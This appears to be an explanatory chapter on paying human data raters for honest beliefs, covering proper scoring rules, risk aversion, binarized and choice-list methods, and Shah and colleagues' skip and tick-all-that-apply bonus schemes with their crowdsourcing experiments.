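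Paying raters for the percentage by which they beat a baseline is a form of "skill score". Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because they divide by a quantity that depends on the correct answers. Subtracting the baseline's score is safe, because the rater's report doesn't affect it.

### How little misreporting costs

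*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) used a version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of winning $8. Participants reported how likely it was that the computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one. When the true chance is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 70% wins 83% and a report of 60% wins 80%. Being 10 points off therefore costs 8 cents on average, and being 20 points off costs 32 cents.

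The loss is small because the expected payment is nearly flat around its peak. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss equals the maximum payment times the squared error, so a 10-point error costs 1% of the maximum. To make that error cost a dollar, the requester would have to offer $100. The CIFAR-10H raters earned $1.50 for labeling 200 images. If they had instead reported probabilities and earned up to $1.50 under the quadratic rule, being 10 points off on every image would have lowered their expected pay by 1.5 cents in total.

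Changing the rule can't fix this without a bigger budget. The slope of *G* is the difference between the payment for "yes" and the payment for "no". If payments run from zero to a dollar, the slope can rise by at most 2 as the belief goes from 0% to 100%. The faster the slope rises around a given belief, the more a small misreport costs. The quadratic rule spreads the rise evenly, so any other proper rule with the same range of payments has a weaker incentive at some beliefs. Schlag and colleagues offer a version of this result as a new argument for the quadratic rule.

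Other rules strengthen the incentive for some beliefs and weaken it for others. The spherical rule gives a stronger incentive than the quadratic rule for beliefs between about 25% and 75%, and a weaker one outside that range. A logarithmic rule with reports limited to 1–99%, rescaled to pay between $0 and $1, gives a stronger incentive than the quadratic rule only for beliefs above about 88% or below about 12%. This logarithmic rule suits work in which the difference between 90% and 98% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

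A small change in the average chance of winning can also hide large changes under each answer. In the Danz experiment, lowering the report from 80% to 70% reduced the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn was red, and raised it from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue. Reporting 89% instead of 99% raised the chance of winning under the unlikely colour from 2% to 21% and lowered it by only about one point under the likely one. A rater who wants some insurance can thus get it by giving up little under the likely colour. Healy shows that under every smooth proper rule, shading the report down slightly from an honest *p* gains *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much under "no" as it loses under "yes", since honesty wouldn't be optimal at any other ratio. At 80% the ratio is four to one.

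### Why risk aversion pulls reports toward 50%

The calculations so far assume risk-neutral raters, who care only about the average payment. A risk-averse rater would accept a lower average for a more predictable payment, and the quadratic rule makes this possible. In the table, an honest report of 80% pays either 96 or 36 cents, while a report of 50% always pays 75 cents. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, treats this as the rule's central problem because a risk-averse person can remove all the risk by reporting equal probabilities, which are uninformative.

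Most risk-averse raters would go only part of the way. Let *u* be the value that a rater places on an amount of money. For a risk-averse rater, each extra cent is worth less than the one before, so *u*′, the value of one more cent, falls as the payment rises. The best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if "yes")/*u*′(payment if "no").

Above 50%, the payment for "yes" is larger, so the last fraction is below 1 and the rater reports less than they believe. A rater who believes 80% should report about 74% if they value a payment at its square root, and about 70% if they value it at its logarithm. Both are strongly risk-averse for a one-dollar bet, but Schlag and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that many people are markedly risk-averse even over small sums.

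Attitudes to risk can also make an improper rule proper. Under the proportional rule, a risk-neutral rater does best by claiming certainty. But the rule is strictly proper for a rater who values money logarithmically, because that rater's utility from the payment follows the logarithmic scoring rule. A requester who knew each rater's *u* could adjust the payments to match, but requesters don't know it. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof that no rule paying fixed sums of money makes honesty optimal for every attitude to risk.

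Two partial remedies keep the money payments. One is to pay very little, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. This helps only if people become relatively more risk-averse as the stakes rise, and it weakens an already weak incentive. The other is to measure the distortion and correct for it. A requester first asks for reports on events with known odds, such as rolls of dice. If a rater reports 74% whenever the true chance is 80%, the requester reads later reports of 74% as 80%. This takes many extra questions, and it fails when a rater reports 50% for a range of odds, because the requester can't tell which of those odds a later 50% stands for.

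### Paying in chances of a fixed prize

The more thorough remedy is to hold the prize constant and let the report change only the chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned this idea, which dates back at least to 1961, into a general method. For a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

1. The rater reports a probability *r* that the answer is "yes".
2. The requester finds out the answer and computes the squared error, (1 − *r*)² for "yes" or *r*² for "no".
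3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The rater wins the prize if the error is smaller than the number drawn, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

If the rater reports 80% and the answer is "yes", the squared error is 0.04. The rater wins if the number drawn is above 0.04, which has a 96% chance of happening. In general, the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error, which equals the dollar amount in the quadratic columns of the table.

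Risk aversion doesn't change the rater's best report because the only possible outcomes are $8 and nothing. If the rater's utilities for these outcomes are *u*(8) and *u*(0), expected utility is *u*(0) + [*u*(8) − *u*(0)] × (chance of winning). A rater who prefers $8 to nothing therefore maximises expected utility by maximising the chance of winning, whatever the shape of *u*. The proof for the quadratic rule shows that an honest report maximises that chance.

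*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, spells out the assumptions. The draw must be independent of the answer and the report, and the error must have an upper limit, which rules out the unrestricted logarithmic rule. The rater must have no other stake in the answer. Raters need beliefs that behave like probabilities, but they don't have to maximise expected value in the standard way.

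The most demanding assumption is that raters combine two kinds of uncertainty into one number. A rater who believes "yes" is 80% likely and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the answer is "yes" and a 36% chance if it is "no". To see that this beats reporting 70%, the rater must weight those chances by their own belief, which gives 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Healy calls this step "subjective-objective reduction" and proves that honesty is optimal under every rescaled version of the binarized rule only if raters do it.

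Experimenters have long disagreed about whether paying people in chances of winning a prize makes them risk neutral. Hossain and Okui recount an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which this method did much worse than paying in money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, cite their own finding that it worked robustly when people faced a single choice with known odds.

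### Comparing a belief with known odds

Another approach avoids squared errors altogether. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a way to find out what a good is worth to someone: the person names a price, a random draw sets the actual one, and they buy only if the actual price is no higher than the price they named. Asking what a bet is worth in dollars would bring risk aversion back in, so later researchers replaced the dollars with probabilities. David Grether described such a procedure in 1981 and Edi Karni analysed it formally in 2009, which is why it goes by several names. The steps are:

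1. The rater reports *r*, the chance of winning $8 that they consider exactly as good as a bet paying $8 if the answer is "yes".
2. A computer draws a chance *q* between 0% and 100%.
3. If *q* is higher than *r*, the rater plays a lottery with a *q* chance of $8. Otherwise the rater gets the bet on "yes".

Suppose a rater believes 80% but reports 60%. If *q* is 70%, they get a lottery with a 70% chance of winning instead of a bet they think has an 80% chance. If they report 90% and *q* is 85%, they keep the 80% bet and miss the better lottery. When *q* falls outside the gap between belief and report, they get the same option as if they had reported honestly, so misreporting can only lower their chance of winning, by their own estimate.

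This procedure is also a scoring rule, with *G*(*p*) = (1 + *p*²)/2. Misreporting lowers the chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule with the same prize. A rater who believes 80% wins 82% of the time by reporting 80%, 81.5% by reporting 70% and 80% by reporting 60%. The procedure removes the problem of risk attitudes but makes the already weak incentive to report honestly even weaker. It also pays more when the answer is "yes", whatever the rater reports, so requesters should avoid it when raters can influence the answer.

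It is also hard to explain. Burfurd and Wilkening (2021), in *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, call it theoretically elegant but note a concern that some participants misunderstand its incentives. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares a "declarative" form, in which people state the number directly, with a "clock" form, in which the offered chance rises until they choose to switch.

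### A list of simple choices

Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting the same procedure as a list of questions, each with two options. With an $8 prize it looks like this:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 1% chance of $8 |
| 2 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 2% chance of $8 |
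| … | … | … |
| 79 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 79% chance of $8 |
| 80 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 80% chance of $8 |
| 81 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 81% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the answer is "yes" | 100% chance of $8 |

The rater picks A or B in every row, then a computer chooses one row at random and the rater receives the option they picked there. Nearly everyone will choose A at the top and B at the bottom, so the requester can ask where they would switch, fill in the other rows, and take the switch point as the report. *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu that is Invariant* (Holt and Smith, 2016) splits the task into two stages to locate this point precisely.

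A rater who believes 80% but lies by switching at 70% gets a worse option in rows 71 to 79 (in row 70 too, if B starts there) and the same option everywhere else. The only assumption Healy's proof needs about how raters treat the random choice of row is that they never prefer a set of options that is worse on some rows and no better on any other. Raters don't have to calculate an overall chance of winning. Healy shows that anyone who meets the binarized rule's requirement also meets this one, but not the reverse. *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* concludes more generally that, under broad conditions, lists need no stronger assumptions than scoring rules to elicit the same information.

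Reading the switch point as a probability also requires assuming that raters judge bets only by the chance of winning. Some people dislike bets with unknown odds, so a rater who thinks "yes" is 80% likely might prefer a lottery with a known 75% chance of winning and honestly switch at 75%. The switch point still reflects how likely "yes" seems to them, but it is lower than the probability they believe.

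The requester can also strengthen the incentive at the beliefs that matter most by having the computer choose some rows of the list more often than others. If raters first pick "yes" or "no" and then state their confidence in that choice, no honest report is below 50%, so the lower half of the rows is wasted. If Option A is a bet on the rater's own choice and the computer draws only from the upper half, misreporting lowers the chance of winning by twice as much. A rater who is 80% sure then wins 84% of the time by reporting 80%, 83% by reporting 70% and 80% by reporting 60%, exactly as under the binarized rule. Healy mentions uneven draws as an option but prefers equal ones because they are easier to explain.

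### Which rule to use

The Brier score is a sensible default for scoring reports after the fact when no money is involved, because one disastrous answer can't dominate the average. The logarithmic score is better where mistakes made with near certainty do the most damage, provided that the answer form limits reports to about 1–99%.

In routine labelling with many gold questions, plain money payments under the quadratic rule are probably good enough. If a requester spreads a $5 bonus over 100 gold questions, each is worth at most 5 cents, and gains and losses largely even out. A rater who thinks about the total has little reason to hedge, but one who worries about each question separately may still hedge.

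The case for a fixed prize is strongest when each rater makes only a few judgments, each with a substantial bonus, as when a judge spends an hour on one AI debate. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends the choice list for the probability of a single event, with raters typing one number and the software allowing only one switch point. Holt also wants experimenters to replace the quadratic rule and its binarized version with choice menus. If a rater answers several such questions, the requester can pay for only one, picked at random, which keeps honesty optimal under the same assumption as before. Raters must be able to confirm the true answer before payment, because a bet on "yes" is worth little to someone who doubts that the requester will settle it fairly.

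The binarized rule is more useful when the requester wants a number other than a probability, such as the score an expert will give an essay. A rater does best by reporting the mean of their belief about the score if the rule uses squared error, and the median if it uses absolute error.

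## Paying raters to skip questions and to state confidence levels

Stating a percentage for every item takes time, and often the requester mainly wants to know which answers to trust. A simpler format lets raters either answer or mark "I'm not sure", but the payment rule must then make skipping worthwhile when they are unsure. If raters earn only a flat bonus for each correct answer, they should never skip, because a guess might earn something and a skip earns nothing.

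Raters rarely skip questions when they aren't rewarded for it. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired workers on the freelance platform Upwork to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections. The workers could enter 0 if they were unsure, and were paid once they submitted a complete file. They skipped about 3% of film plots, although their average accuracy there was only 56%. They skipped 3% of news articles (74% accuracy) and 8% of consumer complaints (79%). The workers were probably confident in some of their wrong answers, and a reward for skipping would not have prevented those.

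### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment for this form. The requester picks a threshold *T* and wants raters to answer only when they are more than *T* confident. Each rater starts with a small bonus, which changes with every gold question:

- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/*T*;
- a skip multiplies it by 1;
- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.

With *G* gold questions and a maximum bonus of *B*, the starting bonus is *BT*ᴳ, so that a perfect record earns exactly *B*.

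With one gold question, a rater who is *p* confident in an answer expects answering to multiply the bonus by *p* × 1/*T* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/*T*, while skipping multiplies it by 1. Answering is therefore better when *p* is above *T* and worse when it is below. Since *p*/*T* rises with *p*, a rater who answers should also choose the answer they think most likely. With several gold questions, the expected bonus is the starting bonus times the product of these expected multipliers, so the rater can decide each question separately. The rater doesn't need to know which questions are gold, because the same choices are best for every possible selection.

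Shah and Zhou's example has *T* = 1/2, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

| Result on the three gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three skips | 10 cents |
| One correct, two skips | 20 cents |
| Two correct, one skip | 40 cents |
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| Any wrong answer | 0 |

The obvious alternative is to add rewards instead of multiplying them. A correct answer earns *B*/*G*, a skip earns *T* times that and a wrong answer earns nothing, which here means about 27, 13 and 0 cents. Raters still do best by answering only when their confidence is above *T*. But a rater who guesses at random on two-option questions can expect 40 cents under the additive scheme and only 10 under the multiplicative one, which pays guessers 80 cents one time in eight. A rater who skips every question also gets 40 cents under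 the additive scheme and 10 under the multiplicative one. Each further gold question halves the multiplicative figures and leaves the additive ones at 40.

The example also shows that a threshold of 1/2 is too low for two-option questions. A rater always considers one of the two answers at least 50% likely, so they never have a reason to skip. The threshold has to be higher, such as 2/3.

The proof for several questions assumes that the rater's chances of being right on different questions are independent, and this assumption can easily fail. Suppose the instructions are ambiguous and a rater thinks there is a 40% chance that they have understood them. If they have, all three gold answers will be right, and otherwise all three will be wrong. Answering everything earns 32 cents on average, against 10 for skipping everything, so this rater should answer even though they are only 40% confident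 in each answer. The additive scheme doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are related.

### Why one mistake costs everything

Shah and Zhou prove that removing the whole bonus after one error, which can seem needlessly harsh, follows from a much milder condition. Under this "no-free-lunch" condition, a rater who answers one or more gold questions, all of them incorrectly, receives no bonus. Given a threshold, a maximum bonus and no fines, the multiplicative scheme is the only incentive-compatible payment that meets the condition.

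The proof starts from a rater who is exactly *T* confident about one question. This rater must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever they believe about the other questions. Shah and Zhou show that this forces an equation to hold for every possible set of results on the other gold questions:

*T* × (pay if correct) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Suppose a rater gets one question wrong and skips two. The no-free-lunch condition sets the pay at zero. Applied to one of the skipped questions, the equation sets this zero pay equal to a weighted average of the pay for "wrong, correct, skip" and the pay for "wrong, wrong, skip". Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating the step for the last skip shows that any record with a wrong answer earns nothing. The equation then reduces to *T* × (pay if correct) = pay if skipped, so each correct answer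 multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*.

Shah and Zhou also prove that, of all incentive-compatible schemes with the same threshold and maximum, this one pays the least to raters who skip some gold questions and guess the rest. But every incentive-compatible scheme must pay something to raters who skip everything, like the 10 cents in the example. If skipping everything earned nothing, a rater who was unsure of every question would do better to guess on at least one.

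These results all still hold if a requester adds a fixed payment to every possible bonus, as long as "no bonus" then means receiving only the fixed payment.

### Several confidence levels

A skip option splits raters' confidence into two bands. Adding "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure" gives three, and the payment can remain a product of multipliers. In one of their experiments, in which raters had to recognise photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, Shah and Zhou used these:

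| Report | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 |
| "Moderately sure" | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| "Absolutely sure" | 1.5 | 0 |

A rater who is *p* confident expects a multiplier of 1 from skipping, 0.5 + 0.9*p* from "moderately sure" and 1.5*p* from "absolutely sure". The rater maximizes this by skipping when *p* is below 56%, choosing "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choosing "absolutely sure" above 83%.

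| Rater's confidence | Skip | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 | **1.04** | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.00 | **1.13** | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.31 | **1.35** |

The requester sets two thresholds for each confidence level: the confidence at which a rater should prefer it to skipping, and the confidence at which a rater should prefer it to the level below. For "absolutely sure" these are 67% and 83%. For the lowest level above a skip, the level below is skipping itself, so both thresholds are the same, here 56%. The thresholds then determine every multiplier. The uniqueness theorem still holds, but its condition now requires a zero bonus only if the rater marked every attempted gold answer "absolutely sure" and got them all wrong.

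Small changes in the multipliers can move the boundaries a long way. For transcribing licence plates, Shah and Zhou used 1.95 and 0.5 for "moderately sure" and 2 and 0 for "absolutely sure", which puts the boundaries at about 34% and 91%. Near a boundary, the choice of level makes little difference to expected pay. A rater who is 90% confident on the bridge task loses only 3% of their expected bonus by choosing "moderately sure", and few raters would work that out. Shah and Zhou leave open how many levels are best, since each extra level collects more information but takes longer and makes the answers noisier.

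### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou tested both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran nine tasks under three payment rules: a flat bonus per correct gold answer with no skip option, the skip scheme, and the scheme with confidence levels. Thirty-five raters did each task under each rule, giving 945 worker-task pairs. The table shows the bonuses for the first two rules, paid on top of a fixed 2 to 5 cents.

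| Task | Questions (gold) | Threshold for answering | Starting bonus, skip scheme | Maximum, skip scheme | Maximum, flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge or not | 21 (3) | 67% | 5.9¢ | 20¢ | 15¢ |
| Licence plates | 18 (4) | 33% | 0.62¢ | 50¢ | 40¢ |
| Dog breeds | 85 (7) | 50% | 0.78¢ | 100¢ | 56¢ |
| Heads of countries | 20 (4) | 33% | 0.25¢ | 20¢ | 10¢ |
| Continents of flags | 126 (8) | 50% | 0.2¢ | 51¢ | 32¢ |
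| Textures | 24 (4) | 50% | 3.1¢ | 50¢ | 40¢ |
| Blurry film certificate | 11 (2) | 33% | 5.5¢ | 50¢ | 40¢ |
| Blurry play script | 12 (2) | 33% | 5.5¢ | 50¢ | 40¢ |
| Audio clips | 10 (2) | 33% | 5.5¢ | 50¢ | 40¢ |

On the bridge task, 7% of attempted answers were wrong under the skip scheme, compared with 23% under the flat bonus. Average pay and time were almost the same. Slides for a talk on the work, also titled *Double or Nothing*, give relative reductions in error of 75% for the bridge task, 60% for dog breeds and 50% for transcribing text. Raters skipped 20%, 25% and 25% of the questions, respectively. Across the nine tasks, the error rate among attempted answers was lowest under the skip scheme, higher with confidence levels and highest under the flat bonus. Answers marked with more confidence were more often correct. Total spending was similar under all three payments, and in most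 tasks slightly lower under the two new ones, even though their maximum payments were higher.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because dropping the answers people are least sure of lowers the error rate among the rest. But that can't easily explain all of the improvement on the bridge task. Raters skipped about a fifth of the photographs and got 7% of the others wrong, or about 6% of all the photographs. If they had tossed a coin for each one they skipped, the total would have risen to about 16%, still well below 23%. The new payment may have made raters more careful or attracted more careful people.

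Shah and Zhou also checked whether the requester gets better labels after combining several raters' answers. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew 3 to 11 raters at random and took a majority vote. In most cases the skip scheme produced fewer wrong labels than the flat bonus, often by half or more, even though skipping left fewer votes per question.

These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the payment formula. The skip option, the warning that a wrong answer could cost the whole bonus and the new formula were all introduced together. A fourth group with a skip option and the flat bonus would have helped to separate them. The low skip rates on Upwork suggest that the option alone does little, though the tasks and workers there were different. Shah and Zhou call their experiments preliminary and don't expect people to grasp the incentives fully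 after a few minutes' work for a few cents. They also wouldn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether raters responded to the exact thresholds.

### Bad luck, risk aversion and faulty gold questions

A good rater faces a substantial risk under the multiplicative scheme. In the 80-cent example, someone who is 90% sure of each of the three gold answers should answer them all, but has a 27% chance of earning nothing.

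| Gold answers correct | Chance | Multiplicative bonus | Additive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 80¢ | 80¢ |
| 2 | 24.3% | 0 | 53¢ |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0 | 27¢ |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 58¢ | 72¢ |

More gold questions make this worse. With eight, as in the flags task, the same rater would get nothing 57% of the time. Shah and Zhou write that extra gold questions reduce the variance of payments, which is true of the additive scheme, but under the multiplicative scheme they increase it for this rater. Two equally skilled people can do the same work, and one can receive 80 cents while the other receives nothing because of a misclick. That is hard to defend as fair if the bonus is a large part of their pay.

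But the multiplicative scheme can give raters a stronger reason to skip. Suppose a rater is 90% sure of two gold answers and 30% sure of a third, which has several options. Answering the third instead of skipping it lowers their pay by 13 cents on average under the multiplicative scheme and by about 5 cents under the additive one. The multiplicative loss is larger because a wrong answer also wipes out what the other two answers earned.

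Risk-averse raters will skip too often. If a rater values money at its square root, a correct answer multiplies the bonus's value to them by only √(1/*T*), so they should answer only when their confidence is above √*T*. With *T* = 1/2, that threshold is 71% instead of 50%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct the payments for a known attitude to risk. For this rater, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each correct answer. Requesters who don't know a rater's attitude to risk could instead use the fixed-prize method from the previous section. The rater would start with a 12.5% chance of winning 80 cents, and each correct gold answer would double that chance.

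Shah and Zhou think risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption on Mechanical Turk, where people do tens or hundreds of short tasks a day and their luck evens out. The assumption is much less plausible for a doctor or programmer who labels one long batch for a large bonus.

Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. A rater who confidently gives the right answer to a gold question with a wrong key loses the whole bonus, while one who skips it loses nothing. In Totakura and colleagues' data, all ten workers gave a label that differed from the official one on 89 of 3,000 news articles. Some of those articles may be difficult rather than mislabeled, but a requester who drew five gold questions at random from this collection would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Under the multiplicative scheme, anyone who gave the same label as those workers would then lose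 the bonus. Requesters should therefore review any gold question that many otherwise accurate raters fail, and repay the bonuses if the key was wrong. A later section covers the design of gold questions for AI preference data, where the right answer is often disputable.

The multiplicative scheme works best for short tasks done by anonymous crowds, with a few carefully checked gold questions and a fixed payment that makes the work worthwhile without the bonus. Random guessing is less of a concern with known experts, so the additive scheme is probably better for them.

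### Missing labels on hard items

Under either scheme, raters skip the questions they find hard, so the remaining labels come disproportionately from easy items. Accuracy on attempted questions therefore overstates how well raters would do on the full set. The mix of categories can also shift. If a collection has 100 insulting and 100 harmless messages, and raters label every harmless one correctly but skip 40 of the insults, the labelled set will be 37.5% insults instead of 50%. A classifier trained on that set will have too few insults to learn from, and most of them will be blatant.

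Shah and Zhou suggest using skips to estimate how difficult each question is and sending the difficult ones to an expert or to more raters. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, also treat each skip as data for training the classifier. If people tend to skip items near the boundary between two categories, a skip helps to locate that boundary even though it provides no label. They tested their method on the consumer complaints from the Upwork experiment, using it to choose which complaint to send to a worker next. With the two largest labelling budgets, it led to fewer classification errors than a method that considered only how likely the worker was to reply. With the smallest budget, a standard method that picks the items the classifier is least sure about did better. They replaced every label the workers gave with the official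 one, so the test shows what skips can add when the answers contain no mistakes.

Their method also assumes that raters are equally likely to skip similar-looking items from different categories, which may not hold in the insults example. A requester can check this by having experts label a random sample of the skipped items.

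## Paying raters for a set of possible answers or a range

A rater who skips a question may still have ruled out some of the answers. A tick-all-that-apply form can record this if the payment gives raters a reason to tick every answer they consider possible and no others. A flat bonus for including the right answer gives them no reason to leave any box unticked, so the payment has to fall with each extra tick. It is hard to decide how much it should fall.

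### Why no payment elicits the exact support set

Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make every rater do best by reporting exactly their support set. Suppose, for example, that a question has two options, and a requester pays 10 cents for ticking only the right answer, 9 cents for ticking both and nothing for ticking only the wrong one. Ticking both guarantees 9 cents, so it earns more on average than ticking only the first answer if the rater gives the second more than a 10% chance of being right. A rater who gives the second answer a 5% chance earns more on average by leaving it out, even though it belongs to their support set.

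Paying 9.9 cents for two ticks lowers the cut-off to 1%, and paying 9.99 cents lowers it to 0.1%, but raters still expect to earn more by leaving out an answer whose probability is below the cut-off. The cut-off reaches zero only when two ticks pay the full 10 cents, and then a rater who is certain of the answer loses nothing by ticking both.

Let *a* be the pay for a single right tick, *b* the pay for two ticks and *c* the pay for a single wrong tick. A rater who is certain of the answer ticks one box only if *a* > *b*. A rater who gives the second answer a probability ε ticks both only if ε(*a* − *c*) > *a* − *b*. For any finite amounts with *a* > *b*, the second condition fails when ε is small enough. An infinite fine for a wrong tick would avoid this, but nobody could collect it. Adding questions doesn't help either, because a rater who knows nothing about the other questions faces the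 same choice on this one.

To get past this result, Shah and colleagues assume that beliefs are coarse: every probability in a rater's belief is either zero or above some known number ρ. With *B* options, ρ must be below 1/*B* so that the assumption also covers a rater who considers all options equally likely. They cite psychological research suggesting that people distinguish only a handful of levels, about seven in George Miller's 1956 paper. This research makes coarse beliefs plausible but doesn't show where the lowest level above zero lies. Shah and colleagues expect raters would give noisy answers if asked for that level directly.

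### Cutting the bonus for each extra tick

Their payment works as follows:

- if the rater failed to tick the right answer to any gold question, the bonus is zero;
- otherwise, the rater gets the maximum bonus, cut by a fraction ρ for each tick beyond the first on each gold question.

With one gold question, a rater who ticks *k* options, including the right answer, earns (1 − ρ)^(*k* − 1) of the maximum payment. The table uses ρ = 0.2 and a question with four options. The first rater gives the options probabilities of 50%, 28%, 22% and 0%, and the second gives 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

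| Ticks, likeliest answers first | Share of maximum if right answer ticked | Expected share, first rater | Expected share, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.624 | **0.64** |
| 3 | 0.64 | **0.64** | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

The first rater's beliefs meet the coarseness assumption, and this rater does best by ticking exactly the three answers in the support set. The second rater assigns less than 20% to two answers, which violates the assumption, and does best with two ticks.

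The general rule follows from comparing the expected pay with and without one more tick. Suppose the answers ticked so far have a total probability *S*, and the next likeliest has probability *q*. Ticking it raises the chance of including the right answer from *S* to *S* + *q*, but multiplies the pay by 1 − ρ. It is worthwhile if

(*S* + *q*)(1 − ρ) > *S*, which is the same as *q*/(*S* + *q*) > ρ.

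A rater should therefore tick answers in order, starting with the most likely, as long as each new answer makes up more than a fraction ρ of the total probability ticked, including its own. The first rater should tick the third answer, which makes up 22% of the total, but the second rater should leave it out because it makes up only 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. Once an answer fails this test, all the rest fail too, because each is no more likely than the one before and the total keeps growing.

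This makes ρ more useful as a setting the requester chooses than as a description of human psychology. At ρ = 0.1, the second rater would tick three answers instead of two. But the incentive is weak, as it was for single probabilities. If the first rater leaves out the 22% answer, they lose only 1.6% of the maximum bonus on average.

Lowering ρ to learn about less likely answers also raises the minimum a requester must pay raters who tick every box, which conveys no information. Consider a rater whose least likely answer has a probability just above ρ. For this rater to include it, *k* + 1 ticks must pay at least 1 − ρ times as much as *k* ticks. Repeating the argument for each extra tick gives a minimum payment for someone who ticks every box on every gold question. Shah and colleagues prove that their rule pays exactly this minimum and that no other incentive-compatible rule does. The no-free-lunch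 condition from the previous section, adapted to sets, leads to the same rule. With three gold questions and four options each, the minimum is 13% of the maximum bonus at ρ = 0.2, but 63% at ρ = 0.05.

Under this rule, as under the multiplicative bonus for single answers, honest raters can earn nothing through bad luck. The payment encourages the second rater in the table to tick a set that they think has an 80% chance of containing the right answer, so with three gold questions like this one, they earn nothing 49% of the time. Adding a separate bonus for each question, instead of multiplying, doesn't change which answers are best to tick, but it raises the payment for ticking everything from 13% to 51% of the maximum.

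### Ticking every answer above a fixed probability

Under the test above, whether a rater should tick an answer with a 15% chance of being right depends on how likely the other ticked answers are. Requesters may prefer a plain instruction such as "tick every answer that you think has more than a 20% chance of being right". Shah and colleagues give a payment rule for this. Each tick lowers the score by σ, the chosen threshold, and including the right answer raises it by 1. Ticking an answer with probability *p* therefore changes the expected score by *p* − σ, whatever else the rater ticks, so the rater should tick exactly those answers with probabilities above σ. At exactly σ the rater is indifferent, and no payment rule can avoid this.

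The requester then adds a constant and rescales the score so that payments are never negative. With one gold question, four options, a maximum of $1 and both ρ and σ set at 0.2, the two rules pay:

| Ticks | Relative rule, right answer ticked | Relative rule, right answer missed | Fixed threshold, right answer ticked | Fixed threshold, right answer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 0 | $1.00 | 37.5¢ |
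| 2 | 80¢ | 0 | 87.5¢ | 25¢ |
| 3 | 64¢ | 0 | 75¢ | 12.5¢ |
| 4 | 51.2¢ | – | 62.5¢ | – |

Each of the two raters in the earlier example should tick the same answers under both rules, but the rules can give different results. Suppose a rater gives one answer 55% and the other three 15% each. Under the fixed threshold, they should tick only the first. Under the relative rule, they should also tick any one of the other three, because 15% is 21% of the combined 70%. In this case, the fixed threshold produces sets that are easier to interpret.

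A threshold of 20% limits an honest rater to four ticks, since five answers can't all have more than a 20% chance. At 50% or above, an honest rater can tick at most one answer, so the form becomes the answer-or-skip form of the previous section. When the threshold is at least 1/*B*, the form must allow raters to tick nothing, because a rater with no idea which answer is right may not give any of them a chance above the threshold.

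When there are several gold questions, Shah and colleagues add up the scores. They also give a version that multiplies the scores, which they suspect, but don't prove, has advantages like those of their main rule. As with single answers, the additive version suits known raters better than anonymous crowds.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and colleagues tested the relative rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three tasks: naming the language of a displayed text, the animal in a photograph and the texture in an image. More than 200 raters did each task. All received a guaranteed 10 cents, and a random draw assigned each rater to one of four forms and bonuses:

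- one choice per question, with a fixed amount added for each correct gold answer;
- one choice or a skip, with the multiplicative bonus from the previous section;
- tick all that apply, with the same bonus whatever the answers;
- tick all that apply, with the relative rule.

Raters ticked two or three answers in more than 40% of responses. Shah and colleagues compared the two tick-all groups on the number of ticks and on whether the right answer was among them. The groups differed in all three tasks, with *p*-values between 0.000025 and 0.006. These values probably overstate the evidence, because the test treated each rater's many responses as independent data points. Raters' comments were mostly neutral and sometimes positive, and no rater complained about the form or the payment.

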